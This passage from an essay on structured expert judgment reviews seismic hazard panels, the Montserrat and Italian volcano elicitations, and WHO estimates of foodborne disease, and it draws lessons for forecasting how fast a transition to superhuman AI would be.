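Risk Engineering's *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1991) gives results for one site, a uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky. The plant is near the New Madrid seismic zone, which produced very large earthquakes in 1811 and 1812. The table uses the median curves to show the levels of shaking on rock that have a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 5,000 chance of being exceeded in any year.

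| Shaking on rock at Paducah | EPRI | Livermore without Expert 5 | Livermore with Expert 5 | Long ruptures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak acceleration, 1 in 1,000 | 0.21 g | 0.25 g | 0.31 g | 0.31 g |
| Peak acceleration, 1 in 5,000 | 0.40 g | 0.47 g | 0.57 g | 0.62 g |
| Velocity at one cycle per second, 1 in 1,000 | 6.6 cm/s | 14 cm/s | 21 cm/s | 25 cm/s |
| Velocity at one cycle per second, 1 in 5,000 | 18 cm/s | 32 cm/s | 47 cm/s | 57 cm/s |

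For slow shaking, at one cycle per second, Livermore's 1-in-1,000 figure was more than three times EPRI's, and still more than twice EPRI's without Expert 5. Both studies treated each earthquake as a single point, but a large earthquake breaks a fault over a long distance, and part of the break may be much closer to the site than the point where it began. Risk Engineering therefore did a third analysis that included long ruptures, and regarded its results as definitive for Paducah. Those results, shown in the last column, matched or exceeded even the Livermore figures that included Expert 5.

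This shows that removing the outlier, Expert 5, would have moved Livermore's answer closer to EPRI's but further from the better analysis, with the same mistake in both studies. It doesn't vindicate Expert 5, whose high estimates had nothing to do with long ruptures.

### Why the studies differed

The studies had a lot in common, including some of the same experts. They differed more in how they collected and combined judgments. Livermore questioned eleven individuals about earthquake sources, while EPRI used six teams. Livermore also asked each of its five ground motion experts to choose and weight models, with little discussion among them. At EPRI, a small group of analysts held workshops on ground motion and then settled on three weighted models. The Department of Energy (1992) notes that Livermore's models covered a much larger range of opinion than EPRI's.

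Some of the uncertainty came from the format of the questions. Seismologists often use the formula N = 10^(a − bM) for the number of earthquakes per year, N, of at least magnitude M. The values a and b describe a region, and many pairs fit the same earthquake records. For example, a = 3.0 with b = 0.8 and a = 3.8 with b = 1.0 both give 0.63 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more. But if an expert gives separate ranges for a and b, a computer may combine 3.8 with 0.8, which gives four a year, or 3.0 with 1.0, which gives one every ten years. For magnitude 6, the rates from the two original pairs differ by a factor of 2.5, while those from the mismatched pairs differ by a factor of 100. Budnitz and colleagues mention this problem as an example of what goes wrong when analysts don't show experts the consequences of their answers.

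The parameters in models of AI takeoff depend on one another in the same way. An expert who thinks that returns to AI research are high might also think that computing power limits progress more tightly, because both beliefs have to fit the same past rate of progress. Combining separate estimates of each parameter would then produce some takeoffs that the expert considers impossible.

For sites with results from both studies, the Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) let users keep an older set of hazard values or use the two median curves with Expert 5 left out. This gave the department usable figures, but the department excluded the expert after everyone had seen the effect on the answer. A rule agreed in advance, as in Cooke's classical model, would have protected the department from the suspicion that it dropped the expert because of the result.

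Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, this time asking for ground-motion estimates at particular magnitudes and distances instead of weights on models. In draft results for Savannah River, a federal nuclear site in South Carolina, the new mean curve was significantly lower than the old one. The earthquake-source experts had generally narrowed their ranges for a and b, the ground-motion experts had defined their uncertainty more carefully, and Expert 5 had changed models. The NRC issued revised estimates for all 69 sites in 1993. People who had disagreed with Livermore could reasonably ask how much the first estimates had reflected the questionnaire rather than the experts' beliefs.

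### The SSHAC process

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI responded by forming the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. Its seven members, chaired by Robert Budnitz, wrote the 1997 recommendations. They concluded that hazard studies usually disagree because of procedure rather than earth science, so they concentrated on procedure instead of working out which of the two studies was right.

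The committee distinguishes several roles for experts, and one person may play different roles at different stages. A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis. A resource expert knows a particular set of data, for example because they mapped the faults near the site. An evaluator listens to the proponents, challenges them and decides how credible each hypothesis is. An integrator combines the evaluations into a distribution that represents the views of the wider scientific community. The committee thought that confusing these roles had caused problems in earlier studies, particularly when a member of an evaluation panel acted as a proponent.

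The amount of work depends on how important and controversial an issue is. The guidance sets out four levels of study.

| Level | Who makes the judgment | How they learn what others think |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One technical integrator | Reads the literature |
| 2 | One technical integrator | Also contacts proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | One technical integrator | Also brings them together to debate |
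| 4 | A panel of evaluators, led by a technical facilitator/integrator | The panel questions proponents and debates in workshops |

At Level 4, the facilitator/integrator may be a small team. The committee illustrates the choice of level with a bridge in southeastern Illinois. For an ordinary bridge, an engineer could do a Level 1 study by reading earlier hazard studies and choosing reasonable inputs. If a geologist claimed that large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years, the integrator in a Level 2 study would ask the geologist how anyone knows the size and age of those earthquakes. If the bridge were the largest suspension bridge in the Midwest, the project might fund a Level 3 debate on that issue alone and handle everything else at Level 1. An elicitation on transition speed could divide its budget similarly, with a full debate on the returns to research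 effort and a literature review on questions such as how long it takes to build a data centre.

At Level 4, the facilitator asks each panel member first for a personal estimate and its uncertainty, and then for an estimate of what the whole scientific community would think if everyone in it had the same data and had taken part in the same discussions. The second answer matters more because the committee aims to represent the community. Later NRC guidance, NUREG-2117 and NUREG-2213, describes the aim as capturing the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is roughly the best estimate, the body is the main part of the distribution around it, and the range includes unlikely interpretations that still have some support.

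Budnitz and colleagues say that experts rarely all believe in the same model, and often can't agree on a single probability distribution either. They can more easily agree that a distribution represents the panel's views, and most easily that it represents the wider community's. A person who expects a transition of three months and one who expects thirty years could both accept, without changing their minds about AI, that a distribution fairly describes the views of informed researchers.

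Cooke and Goossens call this type of study a "census" and consider agreement on it the weakest form of consensus. A census can accurately describe a community's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. The SSHAC process relies on debate and on peer reviewers who follow the project from the beginning. It doesn't use seed questions to set weights, so it has no direct measure of whether its experts' 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time.

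### The weight of an outlier

The committee expects a well-run Level 4 study to end with equal weights in most cases, but only if the experts are equally credible, depend on shared data and models to the same degree, and together represent the community fairly. An outlier may make the panel unrepresentative. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity could occur throughout a large region of the United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give that view 20%. If only one in a hundred seismologists agrees with it, the committee suggests a weight of 1%.

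The committee also gives a more general argument. Suppose one member of a panel of n experts holds a view that nobody else in the field shares. If the panel added n − 1 experts, one matching the view of each other member, the lone expert would be one of 2n − 1. If the panel started with five members, the lone expert's view would then get a weight of 1/9, and each of the other four views would get 2/9.

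The rule weights views by how many people share them, and a popular view can be wrong. The committee partly guards against this by treating an expert as an outlier only if their interpretation is far from the others and they can't support it with solid data or reasoning. But the facilitator and the other panel members judge that support, so a correct minority still has to persuade the majority. Seed questions would give an expert in that minority another way to earn influence.

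Counting how many experts hold each view would be harder in AI than in seismology, because there is no agreement on who belongs to the expert community. The share who expect the transition to take months may be large among researchers at leading AI companies and small among economists. A facilitator could therefore produce almost any set of weights by choosing which groups to count.

The committee also says there is no need to reduce an outlier's weight if doing so would hardly change the result. Unusually low hazard estimates have little effect on a mean, so in practice the facilitator will spend more time questioning the high ones. If some high estimates lose weight and no low ones do, the estimated hazard can only fall.

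In a panel on transition speed, the quantity being estimated would determine which experts get questioned, because it affects whose answers dominate the mean. If four experts expect 1, 1, 2 and 2 years and a fifth expects 50, the mean is 11.2 years, and the slow expert contributes most of it. If the panel instead gives probabilities that the transition will take less than a month, four answers of 0.1% and one of 20% have a mean of about 4%, nearly all of it from the fast expert. A facilitator should therefore scrutinize outliers on both sides equally, including those who don't affect the mean much.

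### PEGASOS and its critics

PEGASOS, a study of four Swiss nuclear plant sites, used Level 4, the most elaborate version of the SSHAC process. The plants' owners paid for the study, and Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues reported it in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (2004). In 2005, Jens-Uwe Klügel, a risk analyst at the Gösgen plant, published a long critique in *Engineering Geology*. Klügel attacked both the SSHAC method and the results, including the treatment of uncertainty, and presented other hazard calculations as checks on the study's figures.

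Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005) answered in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* that these checks didn't validate anything. In their view, Klügel had only done further hazard calculations from different and often questionable assumptions, so naturally his answers differed. They also objected that the critique had appeared before the public could read the PEGASOS report. Three of the committee's seven members, Budnitz, Cornell and Morris (2005), responded separately in *Comment on J.U. Klügel's "Problems in the application…"*, and Klügel published a reply more than twice as long.

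Everyone in this exchange had some stake in it. Klügel worked for a plant that might have to pay for stronger buildings if the hazard estimate was high. The people on the other side had written the guidance or worked on the study. The dispute was over the method, and Klügel did not accuse the experts of serving their sponsors. *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* (Klügel, 2016) described them as well-known earth scientists who had worked completely independently.

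Musson and colleagues are right that one set of assumptions can't validate another. But their argument also applies to PEGASOS, because its figures depend on assumptions that nobody could test at the levels of shaking that matter for a reactor. Records of weaker shaking could test the lower part of a hazard curve, but checking the rest would take thousands of years. Klügel and the PEGASOS experts had not agreed beforehand on any test that both would accept.

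More data helped to some extent. According to swissnuclear (2024), the plant operators' association, the utilities ran a refinement project from 2008 to 2013 to reduce the uncertainty that PEGASOS had found. They collected new measurements and used newer ground-motion models. Adjusting those models to the rock and soil at the Swiss sites significantly affected the results. The Swiss regulator, ENSI, later published hazard figures from a "Hybrid Model". The procedure was meant to produce results lasting five to ten years, but it led to more than a decade of further work.

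The US dispute ended when EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC released a single model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States after four years of joint work. According to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*, it replaced the source models that industry and government had used since the late 1980s. The former rivals had agreed to do one study together instead of comparing two afterward. AI forecasters who disagree about takeoff could do the same, but they would have to work faster. Their forecasts can change a lot within a year, and the transition might be over before a four-year study was finished.

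### Disagreement over models

The committee tested its ideas in two workshops on ground motion. Even after long discussion, the experts disagreed about which single model they would use, but they gave remarkably similar answers when asked to divide weight among all the models. Much of the apparent disagreement had come from making each expert pick a favourite. Public debate about takeoff exaggerates disagreement in the same way, since people become known for predicting a fast or a slow one. A panel that asked each expert to put weights on a research feedback loop, a hardware bottleneck and a missing theoretical insight might find that the camps' views overlap more than their public positions suggest.

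Weights are sometimes too crude a way to combine experts' views. Budnitz and colleagues describe two experts whose distributions differ because one accepts a piece of evidence and the other considers it irrelevant. The facilitator studies their arguments and concludes that the evidence is probably irrelevant for very low values of the quantity but can't be dismissed for moderate ones. The facilitator then draws a combined curve on that basis, shows it to both experts and revises it after hearing their objections. A simple average would treat the evidence as half relevant everywhere. Because the combined curve depends more on the facilitator's judgment than an average would, the published record has to include the original curves and the reasons for the change. For transition speed, experts might disagree in this way about whether past speed-ups from coding assistants are relevant to fully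 automated research. Those speed-ups could be informative about the first few months of a transition and nearly useless for the later stages.

Debate can't do much to make up for a lack of data in the range that matters. In California, models fitted to earthquake records and models built from physics tend to agree where records are plentiful. They may diverge within about 20 kilometres of earthquakes larger than magnitude 7.3, where records are scarce and both kinds of model have to extrapolate. Seed questions drawn from the well-recorded range therefore couldn't show which kind of model to trust close to a very large earthquake.

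Budnitz and colleagues add that when a region has only one or two ground-motion models, agreement between them is not evidence that the uncertainty is low. The same caution applies to takeoff models, many of which share assumptions and draw on the same few years of data about AI progress. Even if several of them predicted a transition of about one year, an analyst would have to ask what they had all left out, just as both earthquake studies had left out long ruptures at Paducah.

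## Volcanology: the Montserrat eruption

The American and Swiss hazard panels estimated shaking so rare that checking their answers would take thousands of years. Forecasters at an erupting volcano can find out within months whether they were right. The eruption of the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a small British territory in the Caribbean, therefore shows what a panel gains by answering similar questions repeatedly.

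Caribbean volcanologists already had reasons to want a formal procedure. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recalls that an eruption on Martinique killed as many as 29,000 people in 1902, partly because political priorities came before public safety. When a volcano on Guadeloupe became restless in 1976, the authorities evacuated a large population for several months, but the feared eruption never developed. The scientists quarrelled in public, and their field lost credibility. Aspinall and Gordon Woo later proposed using Cooke's classical model in future crises. Soon afterwards, in July 1995, the Soufrière Hills volcano became active after about 400 years of dormancy.

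### The panel and its questions

Scientists on Montserrat disagreed about whether the first bursts of steam and ash would lead to a deadly explosion. Officials had to set warning levels and decide whether to restrict travel or evacuate people. They mainly feared pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path. The British government asked Aspinall to help reconcile the scientists' views. Aspinall (2010) recounts in *A route to more tractable expert advice*, a comment in *Nature*, that eleven volcanologists tried the classical model and could give officials figures such as the chance of a violent explosion within an hour or two.

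More than seventy scientists and technical staff worked at the island's volcano observatory over the next decade, and nearly all took part in elicitations, including local technicians, whose views a traditional hierarchy would probably have ignored. Participants answered individually and semi-confidentially, which made it easier to be frank about life-and-death questions.

In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone. A Risk Assessment Panel made the first comprehensive assessment that December, and a Scientific Advisory Committee took over in 2003. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that the committee usually met every six months and judged 10 to 30 scenarios each time, typically for the year ahead. It kept the method used since 1997 so that officials could compare assessments. After a significant event at the volcano, the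 old probabilities no longer applied and the committee had to update them. The committee still exists, and Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* (2025) reports that activity was low at its thirtieth meeting.

### Seed questions and a 48,000-fold spread

The organisers wrote the seed questions in a hurry during the first weeks of the crisis. One was about the percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide, and another was about the approximate cost of a well-known evacuation. The organisers meant the questions to test how well people reasoned about volcanic hazards, rather than how much they knew. But the questions were about past events around the world, while the target questions were about what one volcano would do next. In a 2006 chapter, Aspinall concedes that the scores are harder to justify in volcanology than in a field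 such as meteorology.

Under the standard formula, the highest-weighted expert counted 48,000 times as much as the lowest-weighted. Aspinall reduced the gap with a setting called calibration power, which multiplies the test statistic behind the calibration score by a number between 0 and 1. Lowering the power to 0.5 cut the ratio to 174. Lowering it to 0.33, which scores twelve seed questions as if there were only four, cut it to 27.

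The two imaginary experts from the explanation of the classical model show why the effect is so large. At full power, A's calibration score is more than 8,000 times B's. At a power of 0.33, A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.07, so A's score is only about 13 times B's.

Aspinall (2005), in *Performance-based expert judgement*, says the volcano work typically used a low power, mainly because people who commission a study find a narrower spread of weights easier to accept. The low power also gave poorly scoring experts more influence, which widened the group's ranges. Aspinall thought these wider ranges gave a cautious picture of the scientists' true uncertainty. But a setting that can change a ratio from 48,000 to 27 gives the analyst a lot of discretion unless the panel agrees on it in advance.

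### Aspinall's case against forced agreement

In the *Nature* comment, Aspinall used this experience to argue that scientific advisers should measure uncertainty instead of trying to reach agreement. He objected that a traditional committee gives each member one vote, as if all were equally informed and free of bias. In Delphi studies, participants often move towards the supposed leading experts rather than towards the best arguments.

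Aspinall's main example was a 2003 study of old earth dams in Britain. Eleven experts estimated how long a dam would take to fail once water began leaking into its core, and also answered eleven seed questions. Several gave very narrow ranges. The more cautious experts, who gave longer times and wider ranges, did better on the seed questions and so received more weight. Aspinall thought more confident colleagues would probably have overruled them in an open discussion. Neither confidence nor scientific prestige predicted who would do well.

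The experts in the dam study also split into two camps. Some of those who expected slower failure were working engineers, while others on the panel were academics, and the split led to further investigation. Aspinall says camps usually form because the question is ambiguous or the groups have slightly different backgrounds. An analyst who finds two camps on the speed of the AI transition should therefore first check that both had the same milestones in mind.

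Aspinall claimed less for the method on very broad questions, such as what the climate will be like in fifty years. He said it can address small parts of such a question and expose large differences of opinion. The speed of the transition to superhuman AI seems to be a question of this kind.

### From probabilities to access rules

The panel organised its judgments in an event tree, a diagram that divides an eruption into successive steps and gives a probability for each branch. An early tree recorded answers from August and September 1995, March 1996 and August 1996. Its branches covered whether magma would reach the surface, whether it would first emerge as an explosion or as a dome (a mound of thick lava), and whether pyroclastic flows would stay in the Tar River valley or travel north or west.

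Suppose the panel gives a 20% chance that the dome will collapse towards a village within six months, and a 30% chance that the resulting flow will reach the houses. The chance that a flow reaches the village is then 6%. Evacuating the village would reduce the number of people who could die, but not the chance of a flow reaching it. The analysts ran calculations like this thousands of times, drawing each input from the experts' ranges. From the results, they estimated the chance of at least one death, at least ten deaths and so on, for each possible boundary of the evacuated area.

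In December 1999 the analysts calculated the risk with people living in all the areas then in question, and again with successively larger areas empty, which let officials compare their options. Elicitations also informed decisions about public alert levels, including during the winter of 2002–03. Discover Montserrat's *Scientific Report Confirms Montserrat’s Volcano Remains in a State of Unrest* (2025) gives the committee's risk estimate for workers in Zone V, the restricted area that includes the ruined capital, Plymouth. The committee estimated that a worker there, under existing access rules, had an annual risk of death from the volcano of less than 3 in a million. It considered this minimal to negligible, and comparable to the risk from hurricanes or regional earthquakes.

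Aspinall and Wadge admit that few, if any, of the officials' decisions can be traced to specific advice from the committee. The observatory gave day-to-day guidance, and the authorities never formally explained their reasons to the committee. Nobody had set a tolerable level of risk, so a probability alone couldn't determine where to draw a boundary. But most decisions were consistent with the assessed risk. Several later flows came so close to populated areas that they could easily have injured or killed people if officials hadn't updated the access restrictions. As of 2014, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

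### How the forecasts turned out

Aspinall and Wadge checked 110 of the committee's probabilities against what happened, using the Brier Skill Score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The skill score compares the panel's Brier score, B, with the score of a simple baseline, B₀:

Skill = (B₀ − B) / B₀

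Suppose that 2 of 10 possible events happen. A baseline forecast of 20% for every event has a Brier score of 0.16. A panel that gave 60% to the two events that happened and 10% to the other eight scores 0.04, so its skill is 0.75. Any skill above zero means the panel beat the baseline.

Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, reports that 84 of the 110 forecasts (76%) had positive skill. Of the 75 forecasts about life-threatening events, 61 (81%) had positive skill, though both publications give this share as 83%. Aspinall attributes the failures on some important life-threatening scenarios to caution. Aspinall and Wadge report that no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded the size and intensity they had allowed for.

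This is better evidence than most expert panels can offer, but the test was fairly easy. Aspinall and Wadge describe the baseline as "uninformed". If it was close to a coin flip, the panel could beat it by giving low probabilities to dangerous events that are unlikely in any given year. Counting successes also doesn't show whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. And the scorecard doesn't compare performance weights with equal weights, so scoring individual experts may have had little to do with the panel's success.

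One question asked for the probability that, within a year, the first significant development would be new lava reaching the surface. The panel's median answer was 34.1%, with a range from 6.3% to 66.1%. In *Structured Expert Judgement in Volcanology*, Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2022) explain why a probability can have a range, using the example of a die that is equally likely to have 6 faces or 20. The chance of rolling more than 3 is 50% with the first and 85% with the second. Someone who doesn't know which die it is can give the average, 67.5%, but should also report the range.

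A single roll is weak evidence of which die it is, but ten rolls in a row above 3 would be about 200 times more likely with the 20-faced die. Similarly, one quiet year on Montserrat is consistent with a probability of either 6% or 66%, but a long series of forecasts and outcomes can show whether the panel's probabilities tend to be too high or too low. This record is also more relevant to the next forecast than a seed question about the cost of an old evacuation, because it covers the same volcano and the same kind of question.

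The programme used this record to check the committee's combined forecasts, but took the weights from the original seed questions. The resolved forecasts would have been hard to use in the classical model, because its calibration score needs measured values to compare with an expert's quantiles, and a yes-or-no outcome doesn't show what the "true" probability was. For AI, it would be easier to reuse forecasts of quantities, such as how many months a system will take to reach a given test score.

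The forecasts also covered only a year or less. Sparks and Aspinall note in *Volcanic Activity* that officials expect scientists to say how long an eruption will last, which is closer to the question about AI. At the end of 1997, the scientists knew that 167 historical eruptions of this type had lasted five years on average, and that others in the Caribbean had lasted two to four. These figures suggested an end by about 2000, but lava continued to erupt, with long pauses, until February 2010. A good record on one-year forecasts might therefore be weak evidence that a panel can judge how long a whole process will last.

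### Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei

Italian volcanologists have used the classical model at volcanoes where it may take generations to find out whether a forecast was right. Vesuvius last erupted in 1944, and Campi Flegrei, a broad volcanic depression on the other side of Naples, last erupted in 1538. Tadini and colleagues describe three elicitations there.

| Elicitation | Experts | Seed questions | What the experts judged |
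|---|---|---|---|
| Vesuvius, 2008 | 25 | 10 | Types of eruption, their duration and the areas they would reach |
| Campi Flegrei, 2013 | 8 | 16 | Where the next vent will open |
| Vesuvius, 2015 | 17 | 16 | Where the next vent will open |

In the 2008 study, experts estimated the probability that pyroclastic flows from a fairly large explosive eruption would enter each of five sectors around Vesuvius. The median was between 92% and 95% for four of the sectors and 45% for the fifth, where the range was 10% to 84%. The experts had a computer simulation of such a flow to help them. The shape of Monte Somma, the remains of an older volcano beside the present cone, strongly affected which areas were exposed.

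An eruption would finally provide outcomes, but only one for each sector, all from the same event. The vent estimates have the same problem. The 2015 panel gave the main cone a 43.9% chance of being the site of the next vent and an area called Piano delle Ginestre 29.6%, so an eruption in either place would be consistent with the forecast.

The Campi Flegrei panel divided weight among seven different maps of where vents might open. The combined map had an uncertainty of about 30% either side of the average probability at each location. This figure reflects the experts' uncertainty about how to combine the maps, so it could be too small if all seven left out something important.

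Forecasting the transition to superhuman AI is more like forecasting an eruption of Vesuvius than like the forecasting on Montserrat, because the transition may happen only once and the panel may get no chance to correct itself. The comparison is imperfect, since geologists can study deposits from the many past eruptions of Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei.

Because there was no emergency, the Italian researchers had time to test how much the choice of experts mattered. At Vesuvius in 2015 they repeated the analysis separately for junior and senior experts, and for geologists and modellers. An elicitation on transition speed could compare AI company researchers and economists in the same way. In *Software-driven structured expert judgment*, Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2026) have since added an index of agreement among experts to their elicitation software. They demonstrated it on a study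 of an undersea volcano near Greece, with 20 seed questions and 64 target questions.

### Rewarding accurate central estimates

Work on the Italian volcanoes also led to a different way of scoring experts. If the true answer to a seed question is 100, one expert might give quantiles of 60, 95 and 150, and another 10, 30 and 400. Both put the truth between their 50% and 95% quantiles, so the question affects their calibration scores equally, even though the first expert's median is much closer. The information score favours the first expert, but only because their range is narrower.

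In *Metrics for expert judgement in volcanic hazard assessment*, Flandoli, Giorgi and colleagues (2009) wanted to give more credit to experts whose medians are consistently close to the truth. They fitted a smooth curve, called a Beta distribution, to each expert's three quantiles for a seed question. From the curve they calculated a probability that measures how well its central value matches the true answer. An expert's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities over all the seeds, and it replaces the calibration score in the expert's weight. A single bad miss lowers the geometric mean sharply. An expert with a value of 0.5 on nine seeds and 0.001 on the tenth gets 0.27, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.45.

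The scheme was developed for hazards at Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, where data are sparse and a pooled estimate often has to replace a measurement. Central values matter in volcanology because they are often all that the public sees. On Montserrat, for example, the scientists usually left the ranges off public event trees because including them made the trees too complicated. If people will act on a single number, it makes sense to favour experts whose central estimates tend to be accurate.

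Flandoli, Giorgi and colleagues (2011) tested the finished version, the Expected Relative Frequency model, on five sets of expert answers. They compared its scores on held-back questions with those of the classical model, equal weights and individual experts. No method was consistently best. The classical model was generally better at expressing uncertainty, and the new model was better at estimating central values.

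Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, object to measuring accuracy by distance because the result depends on the scale. They ask how an analyst could add an error in a count of bacteria to an error in a concentration of nitrogen. Flandoli and colleagues avoid adding different units by turning each answer into a probability, but an analyst still has to decide what counts as close. If one expert predicts that an AI milestone will take 6 months and it takes 12, while another predicts 10 years for a different milestone and it takes 11, the first is off by fewer months but the second is much closer in proportion.

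## Epidemiology: foodborne disease and COVID-19

Epidemiologists who ask experts how much of a disease spreads through food may never learn the true answer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could often check a forecast within weeks. A panel on the transition to superhuman AI could check some of its answers, but only once the transition had begun.

### Which illnesses come from food

In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a group to estimate how much illness contaminated food causes worldwide. Counting cases of each disease isn't enough, because many of the microbes involved also spread in other ways. People can catch *Salmonella* from an undercooked egg, a pet or another person. Most countries have no data on how common each route is, so WHO ran an elicitation in 2013 and 2014 using Cooke's classical model.

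Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016) report in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* that the organisers approached 299 potential experts. A hundred enrolled, unpaid, and 72 stayed to the end. Most of those who dropped out said they lacked time. The organisers didn't select people by publication record alone, because that would have excluded many public health workers and food safety staff in developing countries.

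The study covered 18 microbes and parasites, plus lead, in 14 groups of countries called subregions. Experts could answer questions about several diseases and subregions, so 72 people filled 134 panels averaging 13 members. Many panels had almost the same members, and only 112 were distinct.

For each disease and subregion, experts answered target questions about the percentage of cases caught through food, water, contact with animals, contact with other people, and other routes. The table gives some of the combined medians, with 95% ranges for food. The African figures are for countries with high child and adult mortality, and the European ones are for countries where both are very low.

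| Disease and subregion | Food | Animals | People | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella* (non-typhoidal), Africa | 46% (13–74%) | 15% | 18% | 10% |
| *Salmonella* (non-typhoidal), Europe | 76% (47–94%) | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| Norovirus, Africa | 15% (1–40%) | – | 68% | 7% |
| Cholera, Africa | 21% (1–57%) | – | 2% | 72% |
| Hepatitis A, Europe | 42% (2–75%) | – | 46% | 1% |

These percentages depend on which point in the chain of infection the analyst counts as the source. If waste water contaminates an oyster and someone who eats it gets norovirus, the source could be water or food. WHO told the experts to count the last step before infection, so the answer was food. Hald and colleagues say there is no single right point to choose, but a study has to define its choice clearly for the results to be usable.

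The shares also have to add up to 100%. If an expert's medians summed to less than 90% or more than 110%, the organisers asked the expert to review them. After combining the experts' distributions, the analysts drew 10,000 random values for each route and divided each value by the total across routes in that draw. If one draw gave 60% for food, 30% for water and 30% for people, the total would be 120%, and the analysts would scale the shares to 50%, 25% and 25%. The final figure for food therefore depends partly on the experts' answers about every other route. Hald and colleagues note that asking about all the routes may lower the estimate for food, because experts then give some weight to routes they would otherwise have ignored.

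### Seed questions from published statistics

Ideally, the seed questions for this study would have been about the share of a disease that spreads through food in a particular place. Researchers had rarely measured such shares, so the organisers used published statistics on related subjects. One question was about the proportion of its vegetables that the most import-dependent subregion imported in 2010. Another was about the fall in child deaths from diarrhoea in an African country. A few were about the future, such as the rate of confirmed *Campylobacter* infections that the European Union would report for 2012.

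The seed question closest to the target questions was about a review of five studies of how much improving water, sanitation and hygiene reduces diarrhoea. That question concerned cause and effect, but most of the others tested whether experts could judge their uncertainty about a statistic that an agency had compiled. An expert might do that well and still be overconfident about how people catch hepatitis A.

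The experts answered the seed questions in an interview, without looking anything up, but they had four weeks to answer the target questions and could consult any source. Their scores on the seed questions therefore measured how well they judged their unaided knowledge, but the analysts used those scores to weight answers that the experts could research.

### How the experts scored

*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that only four of the 72 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, compared with more than a quarter of the experts in other recent studies. It attributes the low scores to the way the study had to be run, since this was the first such elicitation for all the experts and interviewers, and nobody met face to face. That is plausible, but the seed questions may have contributed too, because a specialist in one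 parasite might know little about vegetable imports. An expert who knows little can still score well by giving wide ranges, but may not know how wide to make them.

As in the study of British dams, experts who gave narrower ranges tended to be less well calibrated. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.40. The worst-calibrated experts accounted for most of it, and the relationship was weaker among the better-calibrated experts.

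The pools were much better calibrated than their members. Suppose three experts are each 90% sure of the share due to food, but one puts it at 10–20%, another at 30–40% and the third at 60–70%. At most one of them can be right. A pool with equal weights spreads its probability over all three ranges, so it is more likely to cover the truth but gives less guidance. In the WHO study, equal weighting produced acceptable calibration, but the average information score dropped to 0.51, from 1.56 for individual experts. Performance weighting raised the information score to 1.14 with only a modest loss of calibration. The only performance-weighted pool with a calibration score below 0.05 was the one for lead, at 0.045.

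Aspinall and colleagues report that performance weights gave the better combined score in 69% of the distinct panels, while Hald and colleagues report 62%. In 33 other studies, the share was 97%. All these comparisons use the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weighting. The WHO panels also overlapped too much to count as 112 separate experiments, so Colson and Cooke left them out of their own tests.

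The evaluation doesn't compare the scores of experts from different regions, so it can't show whether those working in Africa judged their uncertainty better or worse than those in Europe. For several diseases, experts attributed a smaller share of cases to food in poorer subregions, where dirty water, soil and animals matter more. Hald and colleagues take some confidence from this pattern, because groups with partly different members independently ranked the subregions the same way, and the ranking fits the data on access to clean water. But the experts would have known about the differences in sanitation, so they could have produced the same ranking by applying one general assumption to every disease.

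### Checking shares that nobody can observe

Aspinall and colleagues acknowledge that the seed questions can't show whether a particular estimate is correct, and that nobody can validate the target answers until the true values are known. They still conclude that expert judgment can provide "rigorous science-based assessments" of foodborne disease. This conclusion depends on the untested assumption that people who are well calibrated on food and health statistics are also well calibrated on routes of infection.

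Hald and colleagues found no epidemiological studies that measured every route, so they compared their results with six national studies of the food route. Four of those also used expert elicitation, so agreement with them would show only that different panels give similar estimates. The other two combined surveillance data with published research.

The largest unexplained gap was for hepatitis A. The four national studies that covered it estimated that food accounted for 6% to 12% of cases, but the WHO panel's medians for comparable subregions were all 42%. Three of the panel's six experts gave answers in line with the national studies, while the other three gave much higher ones. The experts' countries of residence didn't explain the split. The combined ranges were wide enough to include the national estimates, but the medians alone didn't show the disagreement.

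Different definitions explained some of the other gaps. A US study attributed all typhoid cases to food, while the WHO panel's median for the same part of the Americas was 26%. The US study counted only infections caught within the country, and based its figure on 17 outbreaks in 19 years, 13 of them confirmed as foodborne. The WHO panel also included infections caught while traveling, which make up about two-thirds of US typhoid cases and often come from places where dirty water spreads the disease.

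### The second round

WHO commissioned Delft University of Technology to run a new elicitation from 2023 to 2025. Nane, Hald and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026*, report that the study used answers from 160 experts on 40 hazards in 17 subregions. Having learned from the first round, the organisers gave experts training videos and practice questions, and told those whose ranges missed too many true values to consider widening them.

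The organisers still couldn't find seeds that closely matched the targets. They wrote 41 questions on subjects such as food supply, sanitation and disease surveillance, and gave each panel 13. Tailoring the surveillance questions to every disease wasn't feasible. The analysts already knew all 41 answers, which Nane and colleagues call "not ideal" compared with asking about the future.

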